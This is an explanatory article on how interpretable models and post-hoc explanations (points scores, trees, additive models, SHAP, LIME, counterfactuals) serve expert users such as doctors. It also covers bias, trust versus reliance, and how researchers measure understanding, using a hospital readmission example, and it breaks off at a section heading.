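# Interpretability of automated decision models for expert users: complexity, bias and visualisation

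## What does an expert need from an automated prediction?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a model's predictions and use them well. It matters most when a model influences a decision about a person, such as whether to send a patient home, investigate a report of child neglect or grant a loan. An automated decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose prediction or score determines or informs such a decision. Expert users, such as doctors, social workers and loan officers, are trained in the field of the decision but may know little about machine learning.

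A hospital doctor who is about to discharge a patient may see in the electronic record a 60% risk that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, and must then decide whether the patient should still go home today. Such situations are common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models inside their record systems in 2024, most often to predict the course or risks of inpatients.

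This patient's 60% risk is roughly four to five times the average. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.6 million discharges and found that an unplanned readmission followed 11.3% of them in Maryland and 14.3% in Florida. But if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match how often the event happens, 40 of every 100 patients with this score will stay out of hospital for the month.

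The doctor also can't learn from the score whether another night on the ward would help. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model of this kind for a Taiwanese hospital, and they warn that ranking patients by risk does not identify those who will benefit from a given intervention. In the workflow proposed in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, staff use the score only to choose whose follow-up arrangements to review, and they still decide when to discharge patients. A doctor who wants to use the 60% for the discharge decision has to judge separately whether a longer stay would help.

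### Two kinds of expertise

Doctors can contribute a fair amount of their own judgement to a prediction. *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* compared the LACE index, a widely used points score, with the readmission risk estimates that senior doctors, residents and nurses gave for 359 patients leaving a general medicine service. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Pure guessing gives 0.5. Senior doctors reached 0.689, residents 0.641, nurses 0.628 and the index 0.620. The clinicians therefore did at least as well as the index, although none of these figures is impressive and a better model might well have beaten the doctors.

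Expertise in the field is different from expertise in machine learning, which includes knowing how a model learns from data, or why one that worked in the hospital where it was trained may do badly in the next. When a cardiologist and a data scientist look at the same 60% prediction, each is an expert in one of these and a beginner in the other. For this reason Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, reject the single scale from novice to expert. They ask what kind of knowledge a person has (theory, the use of tools, lived experience) and what it is about (machine learning, the field the data come from, the wider social setting). Expertise in the field can also help a person assess a model. They cite interviews in which medical practitioners who wanted a primer on AI already understood, from other clinical technologies, that a model's output would not be perfect,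 and could propose cases to test it on.

### Four things the doctor might want

The doctor may want to follow how the model arrived at its figure. With a points score, the doctor can do this by hand. LACE, for example, awards points for the length of the stay, the urgency of the admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits, and Wang and colleagues counted ten points as high risk. The readmission measure of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, combines age with more than 100 other variables, too many to add up on a ward round.

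An expert also needs to know whether a prediction fits the particular case. A doctor might follow every step and still doubt the result because the patient's daughter has just moved in to look after him and the model has no input for family support. The patient may also be unlike the people in the training data. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, addresses this need. Decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The agency therefore recommends a plain-language account of the data, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients, and a notice when an expected input is missing or corrupted.

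An expert also needs to notice when the model is wrong, which is hard when the prediction is a percentage, because a single outcome can't show whether it was right. If a patient given a 60% risk stays well all month, 60% may still have been the right estimate. In a single case, a doctor can usually catch a mistake only by finding its cause, such as a mistyped laboratory value, an illness recorded twice, or a rare combination of conditions that the model handles badly. Other errors show up only when somebody counts outcomes over many patients, which a doctor at the bedside can seldom do.

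Finally, the doctor may have to justify the decision to the patient who wants to leave, or to the colleague who needs the bed. Intensive-care and emergency clinicians expressed this need in interviews that Suresh and colleagues cite, and so did the head of AI at a bank that had to explain automated credit evaluations to customers. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describe the same need higher up an organisation. Decision makers could understand a simple statistical model and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators, but they could no longer do so with deep neural networks.

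Justification is the easiest of these needs to appear to meet with a poor explanation, because a tidy story about the prediction will satisfy a patient even if its fidelity is low. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as one aim of explanation, but only when it results from the listener understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

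### Interpretability is something people show

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that interpretability must be judged by how people use a model, and cannot be inferred simply from few inputs or visible weights. Designers can change the number of inputs or how much of the model is displayed, but researchers can only tell how these choices affect interpretability by measuring whether people predict the model's output, follow it when they should and catch its errors.

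Their own experiments support the definition. They recruited 3,800 people online, laypeople rather than property experts, to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a model with two inputs were the best at simulation, which means predicting the model's output for a given case. Yet in most of the experiments, seeing the workings made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Showing the workings therefore made the model more interpretable by one test and less by the other, which an engineer could not have foreseen by inspecting only the model.

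There is tentative evidence of a similar split among people with relevant training. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) had 43 users, a mix of subject experts and data scientists, try out systems that build models automatically and then fill in a long questionnaire. Answers about making sense of the results and answers about how the system had produced them formed separate clusters, with a correlation of only 0.33. The sample was small, the ratings were self-reported, and one question, on explaining the reasoning behind a prediction, belonged to both clusters. Still, the finding fits the doctor's case, since a doctor can correctly read 60% as "this patient will probably be back" without knowing where the number came from.

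A claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it names a user and a task. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, argue similarly that how much transparency hospitals need, of what kind and for whom, should be determined by asking and testing. They asked a panel at Geneva University Hospitals that included patients, students and software developers, with health professionals making up about a third. The panel rated human review of automated decisions, which is not a form of explanation, as the most critical item.

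Designers can help users understand a model in two broad ways. They can build a readable model, one small or regular enough for a person to follow directly, such as a points score, a short decision tree or an additive model, in which each input makes a separate contribution to the total. Or they can keep a model that nobody can follow and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. The most common type is a feature attribution, which gives each input a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, somebody has to check its fidelity to the model. Neither approach guarantees that the user understands the prediction. For example, a doctor who sees only the LACE total, without the table of points, cannot see how each input contributed to it.

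### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A doctor may think a readmission model is poor and still follow its warning to keep a patient in hospital, because overriding it means filling in a form. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) allows for this case, since a person can have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

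People's trust in a system does not always match how much they use it or how much it helps them. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their human instructors more than AI systems but took their questions to the AI, partly because asking a person had social drawbacks. These students were not expert users, but health-care providers showed a similar pattern in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Decision support made their screening more accurate. Their average trust rating was 4.95 when the screen showed the Centor score, a standard clinical points score for strep throat, 4.65 when it showed the AI system's performance figures, and 4.62 when it showed feature contributions. A developer who chose the display with the highest trust rating would therefore have left out the information about how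 well the system performs.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of post-hoc explanation for a model that predicts deterioration on the ward. All three types raised the clinicians' reported trust. However, the model had flagged all five patient cases as high risk, so the result describes how clinicians feel about a model's alarms and does not show whether they would have spotted a false one.

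A hospital should care about appropriate reliance, which means that doctors follow the model when its prediction is more likely to be right than their own judgement, and don't follow it when it is less likely to be right. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Increasing a doctor's trust in the model can reduce under-reliance but also increase over-reliance. Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people without a doctor's expertise, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

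### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" has several meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. Estimated bias is a difference between groups in a model's errors or decisions, calculated from a sample and therefore uncertain. For a long time, researchers did not calculate it for readmission models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* covers four of these models, including LACE, and reports that no validation study had compared how well they worked for Black and White patients.

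Wang and colleagues made that comparison for LACE and two other models. In Maryland, LACE predicted readmission for 18.6% of Black patients, of whom 12.8% came back, and for 12.9% of White patients, of whom 11.1% came back. Across the models, Black and low-income patients had more false alarms, while White and higher-income patients had more readmissions that the model missed. Which group is worse off depends on what follows a high score. If a high score brings a home visit, a false alarm costs the hospital money and the patient nothing. If it brings an unwanted extra night in hospital, a false alarm burdens the patient too. Wang and colleagues also caution that the gaps varied between hospitals and may partly reflect who gets care and where.

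In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of US hospitals with predictive models reported testing for bias, and 57% reported testing all or most of their models. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital. These figures don't show whether doctors see any of the test results on their screens.

A model makes a systematic error when it tends to be wrong in the same way about one kind of case, whether or not that kind is a social group. The model in the apartment experiments greatly overpriced homes with more bathrooms than bedrooms. A readmission model might likewise overstate the risk of everyone on dialysis, and an audit by race and income could miss that error.

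Cognitive bias occurs in the person reading the prediction rather than in the model. Regulators worry most about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Both are more likely when a decision is urgent, and the agency does not accept that a clinician can independently review software meant for time-critical decisions. Even when a model shows no measurable difference between groups, its readers can still rely on it too heavily, and a doctor who overrides it more readily for some patients than for others can introduce a group difference into the decisions.

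### What a designer can change

A designer controls three things: the model's complexity, bias and presentation. Complexity is how much a reader must take in to follow the model, counted for example in inputs, rules or curves. Bias involves both how much of it the model has and whether the user is told about it. Presentation ranges from the choice of chart to whether the doctor sees "60%" or "high risk".

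Improving one of these can make another worse. Removing inputs makes a model easier to follow, but it may discard information that distinguished two kinds of patient. A simpler model can also have a smaller racial gap, though. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the model with more than 100 variables ranked Florida patients best, while a short points score had the smallest racial gap. A hospital there would have had to decide whether it cared more about better ranking or a smaller racial gap.

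Error rates by group are honest and useful, but they add more numbers to a crowded screen. The FDA recommends that developers describe how an algorithm performs for different groups of patients, and in the same passage of guidance that they avoid information overload. To do both, it advises putting the most decision-relevant information first and keeping further detail available. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a simple version of this remedy helped their lay participants. They suspected that people who saw the model's workings were missing its mistakes because there was too much to look at. When they added a short text pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared.

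## How do readable models and added explanations account for a prediction?

The 60% on the doctor's screen could come from a model as small as this invented one:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8 × (prior admissions) + 0.5 (if living alone) + 0.03 × (age − 70)

The odds of readmission are the chance that the patient comes back divided by the chance that he doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Statisticians like this scale because adding contributions on it can't push the risk below 0% or above 100%. The conversion is risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% risk. This patient has had two admissions, lives alone and is 80. His log-odds are −2 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4, a risk of about 60%.

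A model of this form is a logistic regression. The formula is the whole model, which makes it a useful test case for explanation methods, because readers can compare a method's report about the patient with the formula and see what the method left out.

### Points scores

Multiplying by weights such as 0.03 is awkward on a ward round. The traditional remedy, as *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes it, is to fit a logistic regression with few inputs and round its weights to whole numbers. The simplest rounding rule turns any weight below 0.5 into zero. Age therefore drops out of the patient's score, whether it is measured in years (0.03) or decades (0.3). The weights for prior admissions and living alone both round to 1, so living alone now adds as much to the score as one earlier admission.

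Another rule scales all the weights so that the largest becomes 5, then rounds them. The multiplier here is 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. Under this rule, the weight for age stays above zero only if the designer measures age in decades.

| | Original weight | Rounded | Multiplied, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prior admission | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Living alone | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Each full decade over 70 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
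| This patient's total | 0.4 (log-odds) | 3 points | 15 points |
| This patient's risk | 60% | 73% | 60% |

The last column is right for this patient partly by luck, because the rounding errors for living alone and age cancel out. On the day before his 80th birthday, he would have had 13 points and a risk of 52%, while the original formula gives 59%.

Designers can avoid rounding by having a computer search directly for the best whole-number weights. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes an earlier algorithm, RiskSLIM, that does this while penalising the number of inputs. The paper also warns against using methods built for yes-or-no classifiers. Training a classifier tunes only the point at which the answer flips, so its totals generally aren't well-calibrated risks. A score could separate "keep" from "send home" well at a cutoff of 10 points and still give the wrong risk percentage for a total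 of 15.

Every points score of this kind assumes that contributions add up. In the patient's score, a fifth admission counts as much as the first, and living alone counts the same at age 70 as at 95.

### Trees and curves

A decision tree uses a series of checks instead of a sum. In the common type, each node compares one input with a threshold and sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) aims to improve this type. A small readmission tree might check whether the patient has had at least two admissions and then whether he lives alone. Both are true of this patient, so the tree would report the share of such patients in the training data who were readmitted. The doctor could repeat this account from memory. It leaves out the patient's age because no check on his path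 uses it.

A decision tree's explanation of one case can't have more steps than the tree has levels. Upadhya and Cohen limit their trees to six levels, so a reader follows at most six questions for any one patient, even if the hospital records 100 inputs. A whole tree of that depth can contain up to 63 questions.

Trees need many leaves to represent gradual effects, though. To reproduce the patient's formula exactly for zero to three admissions, either living arrangement, and ages of 70, 80 and 90, a tree would need 24 leaves, one for every combination, because a change in any input changes the risk. Upadhya and Cohen address this by putting a curve inside each node, so that one question can pick out several separate ranges of an input. On a toy dataset, their tree needed two nodes, compared with six for an ordinary tree.

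A generalised additive model keeps the sum and gives each input its own curve:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

According to Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, these models are interpretable because the reader can plot each curve separately. In the patient's model, the curve for age is a straight line that climbs 0.03 a year. A curve trained on real data might stay flat until 75 and then rise steeply. The doctor accounts for a prediction by reading the height of each curve at the patient's value and adding the heights.

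With 100 inputs, the prediction is the sum of 100 curve heights, so the doctor can't skip any of the curves. As Upadhya and Cohen point out, this makes the explanation of one case as large as the explanation of the whole model. A designer could hide the small contributions, but then the visible ones would no longer add up to the prediction. Separate curves also can't represent an effect that depends on two inputs together, such as living alone being dangerous only for the very old. Some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs to capture such effects.

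Even a plain weight is easy to misread. Mumuni and Mumuni explain that a weight describes one input's contribution while the others stay constant, and that it becomes unreliable when inputs are correlated. If older patients also tend to have more admissions, training could shift some of the weight from age to admissions and the model might predict about as well. The same weight in log-odds can also change risk by different amounts for different patients. Living alone adds 0.5 to any patient's log-odds, but it raises this patient's risk from 47.5% to 60%, and that of a 70-year-old with no admissions from 12% to 18%.

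### SHAP: dividing up the prediction

A large neural network or a model made of a thousand trees needs a post-hoc explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

The calculation begins with the average prediction, before anything about the patient is available. It then adds his inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The attribution for input i is its Shapley value:

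φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include input i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only those inputs. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

For a linear model with independent inputs, every order gives the same answer, and the formula reduces to the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose patients average 0.5 prior admissions and 70 years of age, and 40% live alone. The base value is then −2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −1.4. Prior admissions get 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.2, living alone gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 and age gets 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. Adding these to the base value gives 0.4 again.

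The order in which inputs are added starts to matter if the designer wants to explain the risk itself, in percentage points. If average values replace the inputs not yet added, living alone adds 5 points when it comes first and more than 7 when it comes after prior admissions. Averaged over all six orders, prior admissions add about 27 points and the other two inputs add a little over 6 each. Together, the three inputs raise the risk from 20% to 60%.

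Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among the inputs meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger contribution. This proof is the main argument for SHAP over its rivals. But it doesn't settle what "missing" means, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider often the most consequential choice in the method.

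An explanation method can fill in a missing input from the whole population or from people who share the patient's known values. The two approaches give the same result only when the inputs are independent. Suppose 60% of 80-year-olds live alone, compared with 40% of all patients, and ignore any link with admissions. If age comes first, using the whole population credits it with 0.3. Using similar people credits it with 0.4, because 80-year-olds are more likely to live alone.

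Calculating exact SHAP values for n inputs requires 2ⁿ expected predictions, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, therefore estimates the values from a sample of the possible groups of inputs. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values much faster.

The comparison population also changes the answer. Here is the same patient compared with all patients, and with an invented geriatric ward where the average patient has had 1.5 admissions and is 82, and 70% live alone:

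| | Compared with all patients | Compared with the geriatric ward |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.40 | −0.09 |
| Prior admissions | +1.20 | +0.40 |
| Living alone | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Age | +0.30 | −0.06 |
| Log-odds | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Age now counts slightly in his favour because he is two years younger than the ward's average, although the model and the prediction haven't changed. A doctor who saw a negative number next to "age 80" without being told the comparison group might reasonably conclude that the model was broken.

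Attributions also don't show what causes an outcome. People who live alone may come back more often because they are already poorer or sicker. In that case, finding the patient a housemate would lower the model's prediction without making him any less ill. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are met even less often.

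### LIME: a straight line near the patient

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that most resemble the original. It looks for the explanation g that minimises

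L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and πₓ measures how close each copy is to the case x. L is the weighted squared gap between the predictions of f and g. Ω is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on how many inputs g may use.

A line fitted very closely around the patient would have slopes of about 19 percentage points per admission, 12 for living alone and 0.7 per year of age. The line is accurate only for similar patients. For an otherwise identical patient with five admissions, it gives a risk of 117%, while the model gives 94%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting the line to log-odds instead. Here that would recover the weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.03 exactly, but doctors would have to interpret log-odds, which are less directly related to the decision.

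Ribeiro and colleagues call the match between explanation and model near the case "local fidelity". They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the match on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A similar check would be useful for SHAP, whose attributions have to add up to the prediction but could still divide it misleadingly, since any three numbers that sum to 1.8 would fit the patient's total.

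An imperfect approximation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with either subject. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. A doctor would immediately spot an ID number in a list of reasons, but would be unlikely to notice the problem from the predictions alone.

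LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how SHAP and LIME explanations change when an analyst sorts a continuous input into bins, as designers often do with age. Binning barely changed the ranking of inputs, and running LIME again changed its ranking more than binning did. Most of the instability was in the sizes of the attributions, so the exact length of a bar is less reliable than its place in the order.

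### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the inputs that would alter the outcome, usually the smallest ones. Suppose the hospital labels any risk of 50% or more "high". If the patient didn't live alone, his log-odds would be −0.1 and his risk about 47.5%, so he would lose the label. He would also lose it if he had one fewer admission, which would put his risk at 40%, or if he were 66. Which change is smallest depends on how the designer weighs a different household against an admission or 14 years of age.

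The patient can't undo an admission or change his age to 66. He might be able to move in with somebody, but the 47.5% is the model's prediction for a different patient, not a forecast of what would happen to him if he moved. The counterfactual also doesn't show how much each feature matters. Changing whether he lives alone is enough to flip the label, even though prior admissions contribute four times as much to the prediction.

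*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) describes a relative of the counterfactual called the ceteris-paribus profile, which plots the prediction as one input varies and the others stay fixed. This patient's predicted risk would be 23% with no admissions, 40% with one, 60% with two and 77% with three. The curve doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it relies on the assumption that one input can change alone. A patient with no admissions might well differ in other ways too.

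Doctors often reason from earlier patients, and prototype methods imitate this by comparing a new case with a few representative ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) lists prototype-based models among the inherently interpretable types. In such a model the comparison produces the prediction. Software can also find similar patients after some other model has made its prediction, but their similarity may not have affected that prediction.

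Which stored patient is the closest match depends on how similarity is measured. For example, two stored patients might both live alone, one aged 80 with one admission and the other aged 60 with two. The first differs from the doctor's patient by one admission, and the second by 20 years of age. In raw units the first is much closer, because 1 is less than 20. Under the model's weights the second is closer, because 20 years of age counts for less (0.6) than one admission (0.8). If the closest match came back to hospital within a week, the doctor may remember that case better than the 40% of comparable patients who did not come back.

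### When explanations disagree

SHAP gives living alone and age the same attribution, 0.3 each. LIME, fitted to the log-odds, gives them coefficients of 0.5 and 0.03. Both are correct because LIME's numbers are weights per unit, while SHAP's are contributions relative to an average patient. A doctor who saw both lists without knowing this could not tell whether age mattered.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements between methods about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one method but made denial less likely according to another.

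The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several models and datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, covers 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. However, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when explaining how a model classified images. In a further online study of technically trained people who work with these methods, 86% of responses showed that the respondent either resolved conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them. A loan officer who gets only one explanation wouldn't find out that another method disagrees.

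Changing the model can have a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings from tree-based and linear models disagreed especially often. Two models can give the same answer while assigning quite different risks, however, so some of the disagreement is less surprising than it sounds.

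Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should report those assumptions too. They also cite evidence that someone who wants to mislead can produce almost any attribution while hardly changing the prediction. Readable models avoid the problem of fidelity because the model is the explanation. But someone still has to choose which account of the model to show readers, because SHAP and LIME differed here on a model with three weights.

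### Do people notice what is missing?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead someone who reads too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 laypeople recruited online in the UK, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The researchers chose readable models so that any misunderstanding would come from the reader, not from poor fidelity.

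There were four types of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree

For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to show whether only one of the statements was true or false. For instance, the importance chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values would raise or lower the predicted risk.

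When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the two-input map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Guessing would give about 33%. When the explanation didn't give enough information, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, and the two most understandable types did worse. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average. With the importance chart, participants who drew conclusions it didn't support were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

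People overinterpreted the decision tree's explanations more than the logistic regression's. For example, they tended to assume that the input in the tree's first question was the most important, which isn't necessarily true. With counterfactuals, they tended to assume that the inputs mentioned mattered most. The doctor's patient shows why this is a mistake, because living alone flips his label but contributes far less than his admissions.

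More educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement, but the study can't show how doctors would do. Medical knowledge might help a doctor notice a gap in an explanation, or it might lead the doctor to fill the gap without noticing. For example, a doctor who already believes that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes may not notice that the chart doesn't show the direction of the effect. The statements also differed between explanation types, so part of the difference in scores may be because some statements were harder.

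Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of limitations would solve the problem because any explanation leaves out too much to list. They suggest pairing explanations that each supply what the other leaves out, such as a counterfactual and an importance chart, but did not test any such pair.

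## How is an expert's understanding and reliance measured?

Doctors' time is expensive, so researchers often test explanations on other people or without human participants. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort the possible tests into three levels by how closely they resemble the real use of a model.

The least expensive tests involve no human participants. A researcher computes a proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity (how few inputs a model or explanation uses), and assumes that fewer inputs make it easier to understand. Proxies are quick and repeatable, and they make sense for comparing models of a type that people have already shown they can follow. But they don't measure whether anyone understands a particular model. It is also unclear how to use them to compare different kinds of model, such as a score with five inputs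 and a model that compares each patient with five prototypes.

An explanation can score well on a proxy metric and still be useless. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gives the example of counterfactuals that change as few inputs as possible, which often suggest nothing a person could act on. A counterfactual that lowers the readmission patient's age to 66 changes only one input, so it gets the best possible score for sparsity, but the patient cannot become younger.

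At the next level, laypeople do a simplified version of the task. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them, so these tests suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. The tests can't show what a cardiologist would do, because a cardiologist knows things about the patient that the model doesn't.

The only direct test of whether an explanation serves its purpose is to have experts use it in the real task, or part of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanation with one written by a person, which is a demanding standard. Even then, the result applies only to the model, task and group of experts tested.

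### Does the reader understand the model?

In a simulation task, a person's answer counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the person sees the case and the output and has to work out what would change the output.

The readmission formula is so short that a doctor could pass both tests by arithmetic without knowing whether the model is any good. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that laypeople who could simulate a model well did not necessarily catch its large mistakes. Researchers therefore need a separate test of error detection, in which they include cases the model gets wrong and count how often people override it.

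Few studies test whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians were supposed to evaluate explanations of image models. Only six explicitly tested for this protection, and only two of those found it. In one of the other four, ten clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

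Questionnaires are much easier to run, and 33 of the 51 studies used explicit measures of understanding, typically clarity ratings. But people are not very good judges of their own understanding. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists were tested on six types of model output, and they often overestimated their comprehension.

Questionnaires about reliance have a similar weakness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers about relying on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A hospital may still want to ask clinicians which display they prefer, since they might ignore one they dislike.

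### Does the reader rely on it?

The most common measure of behaviour is decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. It appears in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Accuracy matters to patients, but it can rise because people defer to a good model. Researchers also measure agreement, the share of final decisions that match the model's advice, and switching, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, and agreement includes cases where the person would have made the same decision alone.

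Most experiments therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and then allow a revision. When the decision is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the readmission risk at 30%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 45%, the weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5, meaning the doctor moved halfway to the model's figure. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption of the model's figure. Values can also fall below 0 when people move away from the advice, or rise above 1 when they overshoot it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used a scale that allows such values with ten clinicians in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*.

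The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it exaggerates small changes when the two are close. A doctor who moves from 58% to 62% after seeing 60% gets a weight of 2. Averages can mislead too, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway towards the model's advice, or that half ignored it and half copied it. The measure also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to change the estimate.

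For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios that do take correctness into account:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a correct decision / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

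Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person then relied on. If a doctor wrongly plans to send a patient home and the model recommends the same, the ratios exclude the mistake, whereas an older convention counts it as over-reliance. Two papers could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from the same decisions.

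Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model, according to LIME, raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a statistically borderline result. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer drawback of explanations. Participants accepted correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, but those shown examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than participants who got no explanation.

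### Thirty disagreements

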